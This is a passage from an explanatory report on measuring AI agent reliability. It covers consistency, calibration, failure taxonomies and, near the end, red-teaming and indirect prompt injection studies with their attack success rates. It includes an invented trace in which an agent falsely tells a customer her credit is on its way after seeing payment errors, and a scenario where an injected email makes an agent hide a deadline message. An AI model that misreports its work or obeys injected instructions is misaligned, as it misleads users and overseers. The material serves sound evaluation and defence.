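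The three predictability metrics can rank agents differently, which matters if the shop wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help staff choose which cases to check. Another agent with the same success rate reports 95% confidence when it has succeeded and 40% when it has failed. Its calibration is lower, at 0.88, but its discrimination is a perfect 1, and staff could catch every mistake by reviewing the low-confidence cases. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 0.84 for the first agent and 0.97 for the second.

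The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

### What 15 models scored

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran them on GAIA's 165 web and file research tasks and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 that other researchers had found to contain errors. They used one harness for each benchmark.

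Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, while the open web gives an agent many more ways to fail.

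Outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. This means two runs of the same task had about a 72% chance of ending the same way for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent. Agents varied less in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

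In the robustness tests, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when given reworded instructions. Rewording lowered accuracy most on GAIA, where a research agent that slightly misreads a request may run a completely different search. An airline agent that makes the same mistake still has only a few possible actions.

Newer models are better calibrated, but every model was overconfident on the customer service tasks in τ-bench. For most of them, keeping only the high-confidence answers improved accuracy no more than keeping a random selection. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Even the most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, which means its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones at close to chance level.

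Safety improved most clearly. The least accurate agent broke no rules on 67% of tasks, and the most accurate did so on 99%. The most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund, the mistake that would expose the shop to the most risk.

### Trying the metrics on simple cases

An agent that succeeds or fails at random with equal probability should score 0 for outcome consistency. With five runs per task, it averages 0.2 because five results can't split evenly and are sometimes all the same. In general, an agent with true consistency c has an expected score of c + (1 − c)/K from K runs, which is why Agent B gets 0.49 instead of 0.36. Testers can correct this inflation by multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1, and should do so before comparing results from different numbers of runs.

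An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1 on outcome consistency. The weakest agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. A fault in the harness can also inflate the score. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA harness, it found that agents had failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing, and such failures count as perfectly consistent. Reports of outcome consistency should therefore include pass^5, which is 0 for an agent that always fails.

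The first version of the paper had an error in this formula that gave any task with mixed results a score of 0, so an agent that passed four runs in five scored the same as one that passed at random. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, an account of that first version, had already reported only modest gains in reliability across 14 models, so the correction did not change the main conclusion. The Methodology page still prints the old formula, but the correct one is (2p̂ − 1)².

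The fault test may be much easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the software that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per run would see no errors in about four runs out of five. If the experiments worked this way, the near-perfect scores for handling faults are weak evidence of how agents cope with an unreliable payment system.

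Rewording has problems too. In one published example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one rewording names Paris directly, which removes a step. The score also compares total accuracy before and after rewording, so an agent that starts failing ten tasks and starts passing ten others gets a perfect 1. The shop would learn more by counting the requests whose result changed, after allowing for how many change when it reruns the original wording.

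The combined safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one agent sends money to the wrong customer in 3 of 1,000 runs, each weighted 1, while another commits 12 trivial breaches in the same number of runs, each weighted 0.25. Both score 0.997. The weights are also debatable. The judge's instructions rate exposing personal data as "high" severity, 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula gives those scores the medium weight of 0.5. A shop can avoid both problems by listing its severe failures individually.

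### Whether better models make this unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect, because an agent that is always right is also consistent and can truthfully claim certainty every time. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder tasks. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can behave as differently as Agents A and B.

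That answer is right in principle, but their own data partly support the objection. The six agents with the highest overall reliability on the tracker are also the six most accurate, and across all 15 the correlation between the two scores is about 0.92. Some of this comes from how the Brier score works. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it appears more predictable as it gets more accurate, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker has a Brier score of 0.81, hardly better than it would get by claiming certainty every time. Accuracy is therefore a fair first guide to an agent's overall reliability, but not to whether it can flag its own mistakes.

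Kelly and colleagues found that top models still miss some elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 simple prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic abilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model answers correctly every time, even when the question changes slightly, rather than whether it can do so once. Frontier models have made significant progress on it in six months.

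The exam tests only question answering, so it leaves out tools, memory and long runs. Google is also inviting the public to submit everyday questions that today's models get wrong. That will keep the exam difficult, but a benchmark built from known failures can't show how often models fail in everyday use. The shop could still borrow the design by keeping a few dozen very easy requests, each in several versions, and rerunning them all whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

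Another objection is that variation can be useful. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a bad one, and a programmer who can test several attempts would prefer Agent B to Agent A. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let testers drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit the job. They also argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Because a seller could choose whichever weights make its product look best, a buyer should settle the weights before seeing the scores.

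### Systematic and erratic errors

Consistency scores show that an agent's results vary, but not how much of its error comes from that variation. If the shop's agent always refunds voucher orders entirely to the card, changing its instructions may fix the problem, but if it does something different on each attempt, no single instruction is obviously wrong.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard piece of statistics. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average:

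error = bias² + variance

Their measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance divided by the total error. For a task that an agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Agent A's failures all come from tasks with p = 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. Agent B's is 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench software repairs and AI safety questions. On all of them, errors were more erratic when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

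Reasoning is usually longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were substantially more erratic than shorter ones, but about as accurate. An unusually long run therefore suggests that another run might end differently, but it is a poor sign that the result is wrong.

Larger models weren't consistently more predictable. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more systematic as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions stayed as erratic or became more so, though this trend was noisy. Larger models can look erratic partly because error-incoherence can rise as failures become rarer. If Agent B improved until it passed every task 99% of the time, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.8 to 0.99, because its few remaining failures would all be flukes. Since even a very good agent can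 have a high value, interpreting it requires knowing the error rate too.

Combining several attempts reduces erratic error. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias didn't change. But this works only when an agent can try again from the same starting point, so it would help the shop with draft replies but not with payments.

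Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited. The tasks all had clear targets, and the researchers saw no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They acknowledge that where such a mismatch exists, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. The models they tested are also well behind today's best. GPT-5's repeated runs on METR's tasks showed that not all agents' failures look erratic at the level of whole tasks. The shop would need to rerun its own failed requests to find out whether its errors are erratic or systematic.

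### How many runs a claim needs

Five successes in five runs are less convincing than they look, since Agent B achieves this on a third of its tasks. As stated earlier, if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound is the failure probability p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. That chance is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−pn) for small p. Since exp(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, pn is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

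After five runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (this is the exact figure, because the approximation is too rough for so few runs). Thirty clean runs lower the limit to about 10%, 300 to 1%, and 3,000 to 0.1%. If one of n runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if three fail, it rises to about 7.8/n. In the invented profile at the start of this report, the agent sent money to the wrong customer in 3 of 1,000 runs, so by this calculation the true rate could be nearly 0.8%.

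Even that is too optimistic, because the 1,000 runs were 200 conversations repeated five times. They count as 1,000 independent results only if the agent behaves like Agent B, whose runs are independent of each other. If it behaves like Agent A, the repeats only confirm the first run, so the test contains just 200 independent results, and a test with no failures would put the limit at 1.5% of requests instead of 0.3%. A shop that wants to bound its failure rate should spend its budget on new requests, and repeat a smaller number of them to find out whether the agent's failures are systematic.

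The count also depends on what the shop calls a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They would count an agent as successful when it notices that it lacks information and hands the case to a person. That is sensible for a difficult gift order, but an agent that handed over every case would then have a perfect record, so the shop should count handovers separately.

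Testing for rare and severe failures can take an impractical number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for safety equipment, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Showing this would take 300,000 clean runs. ShellBench's tasks cost $0.19 to $1.10 per run with two OpenAI models. At those prices, the runs would cost between $57,000 and $330,000, and the shop might have to pay again after an update. Showing that a system meets the aviation target described earlier would take 3 billion clean flight hours.

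Adding a second agent to check the first isn't an easy fix, because the two may share flaws. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. The shop therefore can't multiply two failure rates of 1% and expect only one bad refund in 10,000 to get past both agents.

Engineers often study rare failures by provoking them, a method called accelerated testing. The shop could write 1,000 test conversations in which two customers share a surname or one customer has two open orders. If the agent pays the wrong person in 20 of them, and one real request in 1,000 has either feature, then the mix-up should affect about one request in 50,000. Ordinary testing would need a very large sample to measure a rate that low. But the estimate covers only this cause, which the shop has to think of first.

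For some failures, a fixed check is better than any amount of testing. The shop's payment system could block any refund to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. Developers can read and test that rule like any other conventional software, and it still applies if the shop changes its model. Rabanser and colleagues list such checks as a subject for further research, because it isn't yet clear how much of an agent's behaviour they can cover. It would be hard, for example, to write a rule that detects whether a message has given away the price of a present.

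## Reading the records of runs to find why agents fail

Before the shop can write a rule that blocks bad refunds, it has to know what causes them. Repeated runs show which requests fail, but not why. *MASLab* (2025), which compares systems made of several cooperating agents, tested one called AgentVerse on maths problems with a fairly small Qwen model. AgentVerse failed many of them, and in 57% of those failures it never produced a final answer because the model had put its output in the wrong format. A score counts these failures together with the wrong answers, although a model that is better at maths might not fix them.

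In an invented example, Priya Shah wants to return a scarf that her brother gave her, and she asks for store credit. The run fails because the payment system has no record of any credit. The trace contains these steps:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent read Priya's message, which included the number on her gift receipt |
| 2 | It searched the orders by her surname instead of the receipt number |
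| 3 | The database listed two scarves, bought by two different people called Shah, and the agent picked the first without asking |
| 4 | It wrote "order confirmed" in its notes |
| 5 | It arranged the return postage with Priya |
| 6 | It requested the credit, and the payment tool returned an error because the shop had already refunded that order |
| 7 | It sent the same request twice more and got the same error |
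| 8 | It told Priya that her credit was on its way and ended the run |

An agent that did nothing would have got the same failing mark, but the trace shows at least four separate mistakes that the shop could try to prevent.

### From a pile of traces to a list of failure modes

A single trace can't show how common a failure is. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn many traces into counts of failures. It covers seven systems in which agents with different roles, such as programmer and tester, pass messages to one another.

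Expert annotators began by reading about 150 traces, many of them thousands of lines long, and described each problem in their own words. They didn't choose from a ready-made list, which would have steered them towards problems somebody had already thought of. They then compared notes, merged similar descriptions into categories, and kept reading until new traces showed no new kinds of failure.

The next step was to check whether different people would apply the categories the same way. Annotators independently labelled the same traces, discussed their disagreements and rewrote unclear definitions. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure is high, but these annotators had helped write the definitions,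 so a newcomer working only from the written version might agree with them less often.

Reading every trace by hand would take too long, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some labelled examples to an LLM judge. It agreed with the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. If the judge and the people used the labels equally often, these figures imply that any given failure mode was present in only about 15% of cases. A judge that never reported a failure would then have been right about 85% of the time, so the kappa is more informative than the raw agreement. Under the same assumption, the real judge missed about one in five failures, and about one in five of its reports was false.

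Cemri and colleagues then ran the judge on a larger collection of 1,642 traces. The percentages below are shares of all the failures it found, and one trace can contain several.

| Group | Failure mode | What the agent does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Disobeying the task | Ignores a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying its role | Does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | Redoes work it has finished | 15.7% |
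| | Losing the history | Forgets recent exchanges and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | Carries on after the task is finished | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Resetting the conversation | Starts again for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | Guesses when information is missing or unclear | 6.8% |
| | Derailing | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
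| | Withholding information | Doesn't pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring input | Disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | Does something other than what it had just concluded | 13.2% |
| Task verification (24%) | Stopping early | Ends before reaching the goal | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | Lets errors through unexamined | 8.2% |
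| | Incorrect checks | Examines the work and wrongly approves it | 9.1% |

Most of these modes can also occur in a single agent, so the shop could start from this list. In Priya's run, the agent failed to ask for clarification at step 3 and repeated a step at step 7. The nearest label for its last message is "missing checks", which fits less well because the agent had seen the error three times and still reported success.

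The frequencies are less reliable than the categories because they come from an imperfect judge and depend on which systems and tasks the researchers sampled. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 traces, in which the three groups' shares were 42%, 37% and 21%. The shop would need to count its own failures before deciding which to fix first.

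Evaluators should also read some successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its taxonomy only from runs that ended in a wrong answer, and acknowledges that this leaves out problems in correct runs. If an agent repeats steps just as often when it succeeds, repetition probably isn't why it fails. An agent can also break rules or hack its reward in a run that passes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes using automated monitors to catch reward hacking.

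### Which failures newer models still make

These counts come from models well behind today's. The 2026 taxonomies don't show which failure modes have become rarer since then, because they define new categories instead of recounting the old ones on newer models.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that at least some of the old modes persist. It matches three cases of agents making forecasts together to the categories of Cemri and colleagues. In one, agents criticised each other's forecasts until they had talked a correct minority out of its view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are failures of communication and of verification, but three cases can't show how common either is.

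The remaining case, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their views, had no clear match. The paper places it closest to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, but in the original list mode 2.4 is withholding information. Labels evidently change meaning between research groups, so anyone comparing counts from two studies should compare the definitions first.

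### Finding the step that caused the failure

Labelling a trace shows what went wrong in it, but not which mistake made the run fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call that mistake the decisive error. They define it as the earliest mistake whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would turn failure into success.

Taken literally, this definition nearly always picks the first mistake, even one from which the agent could easily have recovered, because the imagined correction also repairs everything after it. In Priya's run, that is step 2. But the agent could still have asked her at step 3 which order was hers, and many readers would blame that step instead. The study's three expert annotators had to judge which mistakes were most serious, which they found hard. They needed 84 hours to label 184 failures, or nearly half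 an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model, usually GPT-4o, could identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It named the right agent more often when it read the whole log at once (53.5% on average), and the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time (only 14.2%). Some results were worse than random guessing. On logs of up to ten steps, for example, a random guess finds the right step 19% of the time, but the model found it about 13% of the time when it read the whole log. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

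On the logs from a more mature system, naming the agent first and then searching only that agent's steps raised accuracy at picking the right step from 7.9% to 12.3%, though it used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. A reasoning model, o1, reached 13.8% without this two-stage search. When any answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct, reading the whole log at once succeeded 43% of the time, which is good enough to tell a person where to start reading. Today's models may do considerably better, but *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a newer attribution method, still calls the question of why agents leave their intended path a critical research gap.

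The automated methods were often wrong about single runs, but across runs all of them correctly identified which agent in the mature system made the most decisive errors. A developer could therefore use them to decide which component to work on, but couldn't rely on them to explain one customer's complaint.

For an important failure, the shop can test which step was decisive instead of asking for an opinion. It restores the test environment to its state after a given step and lets the agent continue from there, say 20 times. Suppose 14 of the 20 runs succeed when they restart after step 2, usually because the agent asks Priya which order is hers, but none succeed when they restart after step 4. Then the bad search was recoverable, and the damage came from picking an order and recording it as confirmed. This method needs many runs and an environment that can be reset, but it tests the hypothetical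 outcome that the definition of a decisive error relies on.

### Carrying out a plan without having to make one

Attribution works worst on long runs, which also give agents the most chances to go wrong. A long run can fail because the agent planned badly or because it carried out a good plan badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning and no knowledge beyond a dictionary given to the model. The dictionary assigns each five-letter word a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total.

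If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, and never recovers from an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks possible. This calculation assumes a constant failure rate, as Toby Ord's does, but per step instead of per minute.

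But the failure rate rose as the run went on. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by turn 15. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting a correct addition to a wrong total as right. Accuracy still fell, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

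To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. They call this effect self-conditioning and attribute it to training, since a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were no less susceptible.

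Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have the problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 didn't fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models add far more values in a single reply. GPT-5 added more than 2,100 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432, whereas large models answering directly failed at two. Developers who switch reasoning off to save money may therefore bring the problem back.

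The rising failure rate that Sinha and colleagues found can be consistent with METR's data, in which failure appeared to become less likely as work went on, because METR's curve mixes tasks with different failure rates, while Sinha and colleagues followed the same simple task throughout. Their experiment has no choice of actions and no error messages, so it can't show how strong self-conditioning is in a customer conversation.

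*Pigeonholing* (2026) suggests that models differ a lot in how much earlier wrong answers change which problems they solve. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between the problems it solved with a clean history and those it solved with two wrong answers in its earlier turns was only 0.13. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell, since a model whose accuracy fell evenly on every problem would still have a high correlation.

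### What else goes wrong in long runs

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model, with reasoning off, a ledger of 400 records. The model had to number each record, add two figures together and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Scoring these tasks separately showed that the model failed at them in different ways.

The model's memory for codes got worse during the runs. After step 200, it still recognised most codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, but missed 20 of 80 from 150 steps earlier. It missed only 8 of 80 from 300 steps earlier, so distance alone can't explain the misses. It also mistook new codes for ones it had seen 39 times in the second half of the runs, compared with once in the first. In the shop, an agent with this weakness might tell a customer that it had already dealt with a request she was making for the first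 time.

When nobody interfered, the record number was correct in all 8,000 steps. When Serval secretly added 10 to it partway through, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. Adding a reminder of the true number before each message corrected the error within two steps. The "order confirmed" in Priya's trace could persist in the same way, because the agent reads the note at every later step and never rechecks the database.

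Repeated actions are the most common failure in the table above. The agent may repeat an action because it can't tell what it has already done, or because the harness returns the same unhelpful error each time. In Priya's run the cause was the error, and a message such as "this order was refunded on 3 November" might have sent the agent back to look for the right order.

The harness can also cause early stopping if it treats a message without a tool request as the signal to stop. If an agent writes "I'll issue your credit now" and leaves the request for its next turn, the run may end before it makes the request. The trace then ends with a promise, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a false report of success. In a false report, the agent claims success despite having evidence of failure, as at step 8. The agent's written reasoning may help to tell the two apart, although it isn't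 always a reliable account of why the agent acted.

These problems also occur outside arithmetic and ledgers. In *UltraHorizon*, a benchmark in which agents explore an environment to discover its hidden rules, the longest runs average more than 400 tool calls, and people score much higher than agents.

### How the label changes the remedy

Each mistake in Priya's run suggests a different repair:

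| Label | Repair | Effect on this run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong search (step 2) | Make the search tool require a receipt number for gifts | Finds the right order |
| Not asking for clarification (step 3) | Have the tool return "several matches, ask the customer" | Probably finds the right order |
| Repeated action (step 7) | Stop after two identical errors and call a member of staff | Still fails, but a person takes over |
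| False report (step 8) | Send a confirmation only if the payment system has recorded the credit | Still fails, but doesn't mislead Priya |

The false report causes much of the harm, because it leads Priya to stop asking for her money. Blocking such reports would also help with failures that have nothing to do with gifts. The best place to repair a system may therefore come well after the step that caused the failure. A team that looks only for the decisive error would repair step 2 or 3 and leave the last two steps unchanged.

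Taxonomies differ partly because their designers had different repairs in mind. Some sort failures by phase: planning, carrying out the plan or writing the answer. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a taxonomy by Greyling that sorts failures by the part of the harness an engineer would need to change. Pan and colleagues use four levels: a faulty component, a faulty loop of actions and checks, conduct outside what the agent is authorised to do, and weaknesses in a network of agents or its oversight. In their scheme, the repeated request is a fault in the loop, which calls for limits and escalation, while the false report is a breach of honesty, which calls for an independent check that the agent can't waive. Someone who labelled the whole run "model error" might buy a better model instead of making either repair.

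Only a retest can show whether a label led to a useful repair. Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Clearer prompts and role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming projects from 25% to 34%, and a redesigned workflow raised it to 41%.

A fix can also break something that worked. Serval tried repeating the rules before every record, in case the agent was losing track of them, but the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. Listing the codes the model had already seen reduced those mistakes, but it then got the record number wrong in all 20 runs, after making no errors on it before. If the shop decides to repeat its gift policy before every message, it should rerun its plain refunds as well as its gift orders.

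## Red-teaming under attack, pressure and contact with other agents

None of the tests so far involve someone who wants the agent to fail. A careless customer or a tool crash can cause failures by accident, but a dishonest customer looks for the agent's weakest point. Anyone who finds a message that produces a £90 refund for a kettle they never returned can send it again or post it online for others to use. The shop can't estimate the resulting loss from the agent's average performance in ordinary conversations.

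Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its testers find the weaknesses first. A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and reports an average, whereas a red-teamer keeps adapting to the agent's replies, looking for the worst outcome they can produce. The result therefore depends on the tester's skill, time and powers as well as on the agent.

### From a forbidden outcome to a repair

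Testers start by listing things that must not happen, in terms that somebody can check. "The agent must be secure" is too vague to score, but a program can check that no refund reaches a card that didn't pay for the order. Testers then decide what the attacker can write and see, and how many tries to allow. Then they attack, score the results, fix what they can and start again.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, document these choices well. Their attackers control one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. They can read the conversation up to that point, and they know which action they have to cause. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes a marketing email designed to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

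In most scenarios, an attack counts as successful only if a program confirms that the agent took the forbidden action and an LLM judge confirms that the agent's final reply gives no sign of it. The judge's check matters because a user who notices nothing odd won't undo the damage. Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, since real attackers usually see much less of the conversation. But a more skilled attacker might do better, and a real attacker could send more messages.

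A repair may change the model, the harness or the agent's permissions. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. After a repair, developers need to repeat old attacks, in case a weakness has returned, and try new ones. OpenAI did both when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. The shop should also retest the agent on ordinary refunds, in case it now refuses honest customers.

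### Why prompt injection is possible

Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one stretch of text. The harness can mark the returns policy as instructions and a customer's email as data, and developers can train the model to give the policy priority. But the marks are text too, and the training makes the model more likely to follow the policy without guaranteeing it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) therefore calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug that developers can fix.

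An attack is direct if the attacker talks to the agent, and indirect if the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read. Many successful attacks imitate a trusted source, such as the developer's instructions or the model's own earlier reasoning.

Agents need to follow some instructions in outside material, so ignoring all of them wouldn't solve the problem. If a courier's email asks for a claim number, the shop wants its agent to supply it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a recent benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions for this reason.

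### Measuring usefulness and resistance together

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark that measures both security and usefulness, since an agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure but useless. The benchmark has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Each security test pairs something the user wants, such as a summary of unread emails, with something an attacker wants, such as a copy of the user's calendar. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email.

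*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the benchmark's scoring. After each run, programs inspect the simulated email, bank, travel and chat accounts to see whether money moved or a message went out. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, to check that it can do the task. Otherwise an agent too weak to make a bank transfer would appear to be resisting fraud.

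With both scores, a tester can see how much useful work a defence prevents. Suppose a filter on the shop's agent cuts successful attacks from 10% to 1% but also cuts completed refunds from 95% to 70%. The shop might do better to leave the filter out and require staff approval for unusual payments. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is only limited evidence of security, because the original paper describes its attacks as relatively simple and a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new defence.

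### The public competitions

For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) recruited almost 2,000 attackers by offering $171,800 in prizes. They spent a month in spring 2025 attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. One agent was a medical clerk that must not show a patient somebody else's records, and another was a shopping assistant that must not buy a gun for a 14-year-old. The attackers made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 violations. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

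Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. These rates apparently count whole sessions, since 62,000 successes are only about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts. The two kinds of attack also had different mixes of goals, but the gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. The shop should therefore test attacks through courier emails and product reviews at least as thoroughly as attacks through its chat window.

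Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which hadn't been in the competition. A single try per behaviour caused violations on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had all worked on some model before, so the rates apply less to a beginner than to an attacker who already has a good collection of working attacks.

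Dziemian and colleagues ran a follow-up with 464 participants, 13 newer models and 41 scenarios, all using indirect attacks. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 27.1%, because the scenarios, the scoring and the denominators all changed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has since run several more times, and a new contest with large prizes targets production harnesses as well as models.

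Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes more recent results from Anthropic. On one benchmark of indirect attacks, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol's failure rate was about 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones.

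The two companies even rank OpenAI's models differently. Anthropic found Sol more robust than the other GPT-5.6 models, but Sol had the highest indirect failure rate of the three in OpenAI's tests. A buyer can compare models tested on the same set of attacks, but shouldn't compare figures from different companies.

### Why the number of tries matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

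1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully advertise that its agent blocks 99% of attacks even though a patient attacker would probably get through within an afternoon.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares the formula with results for four Claude models, using figures from Schneier on Security, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat.

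| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, on a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

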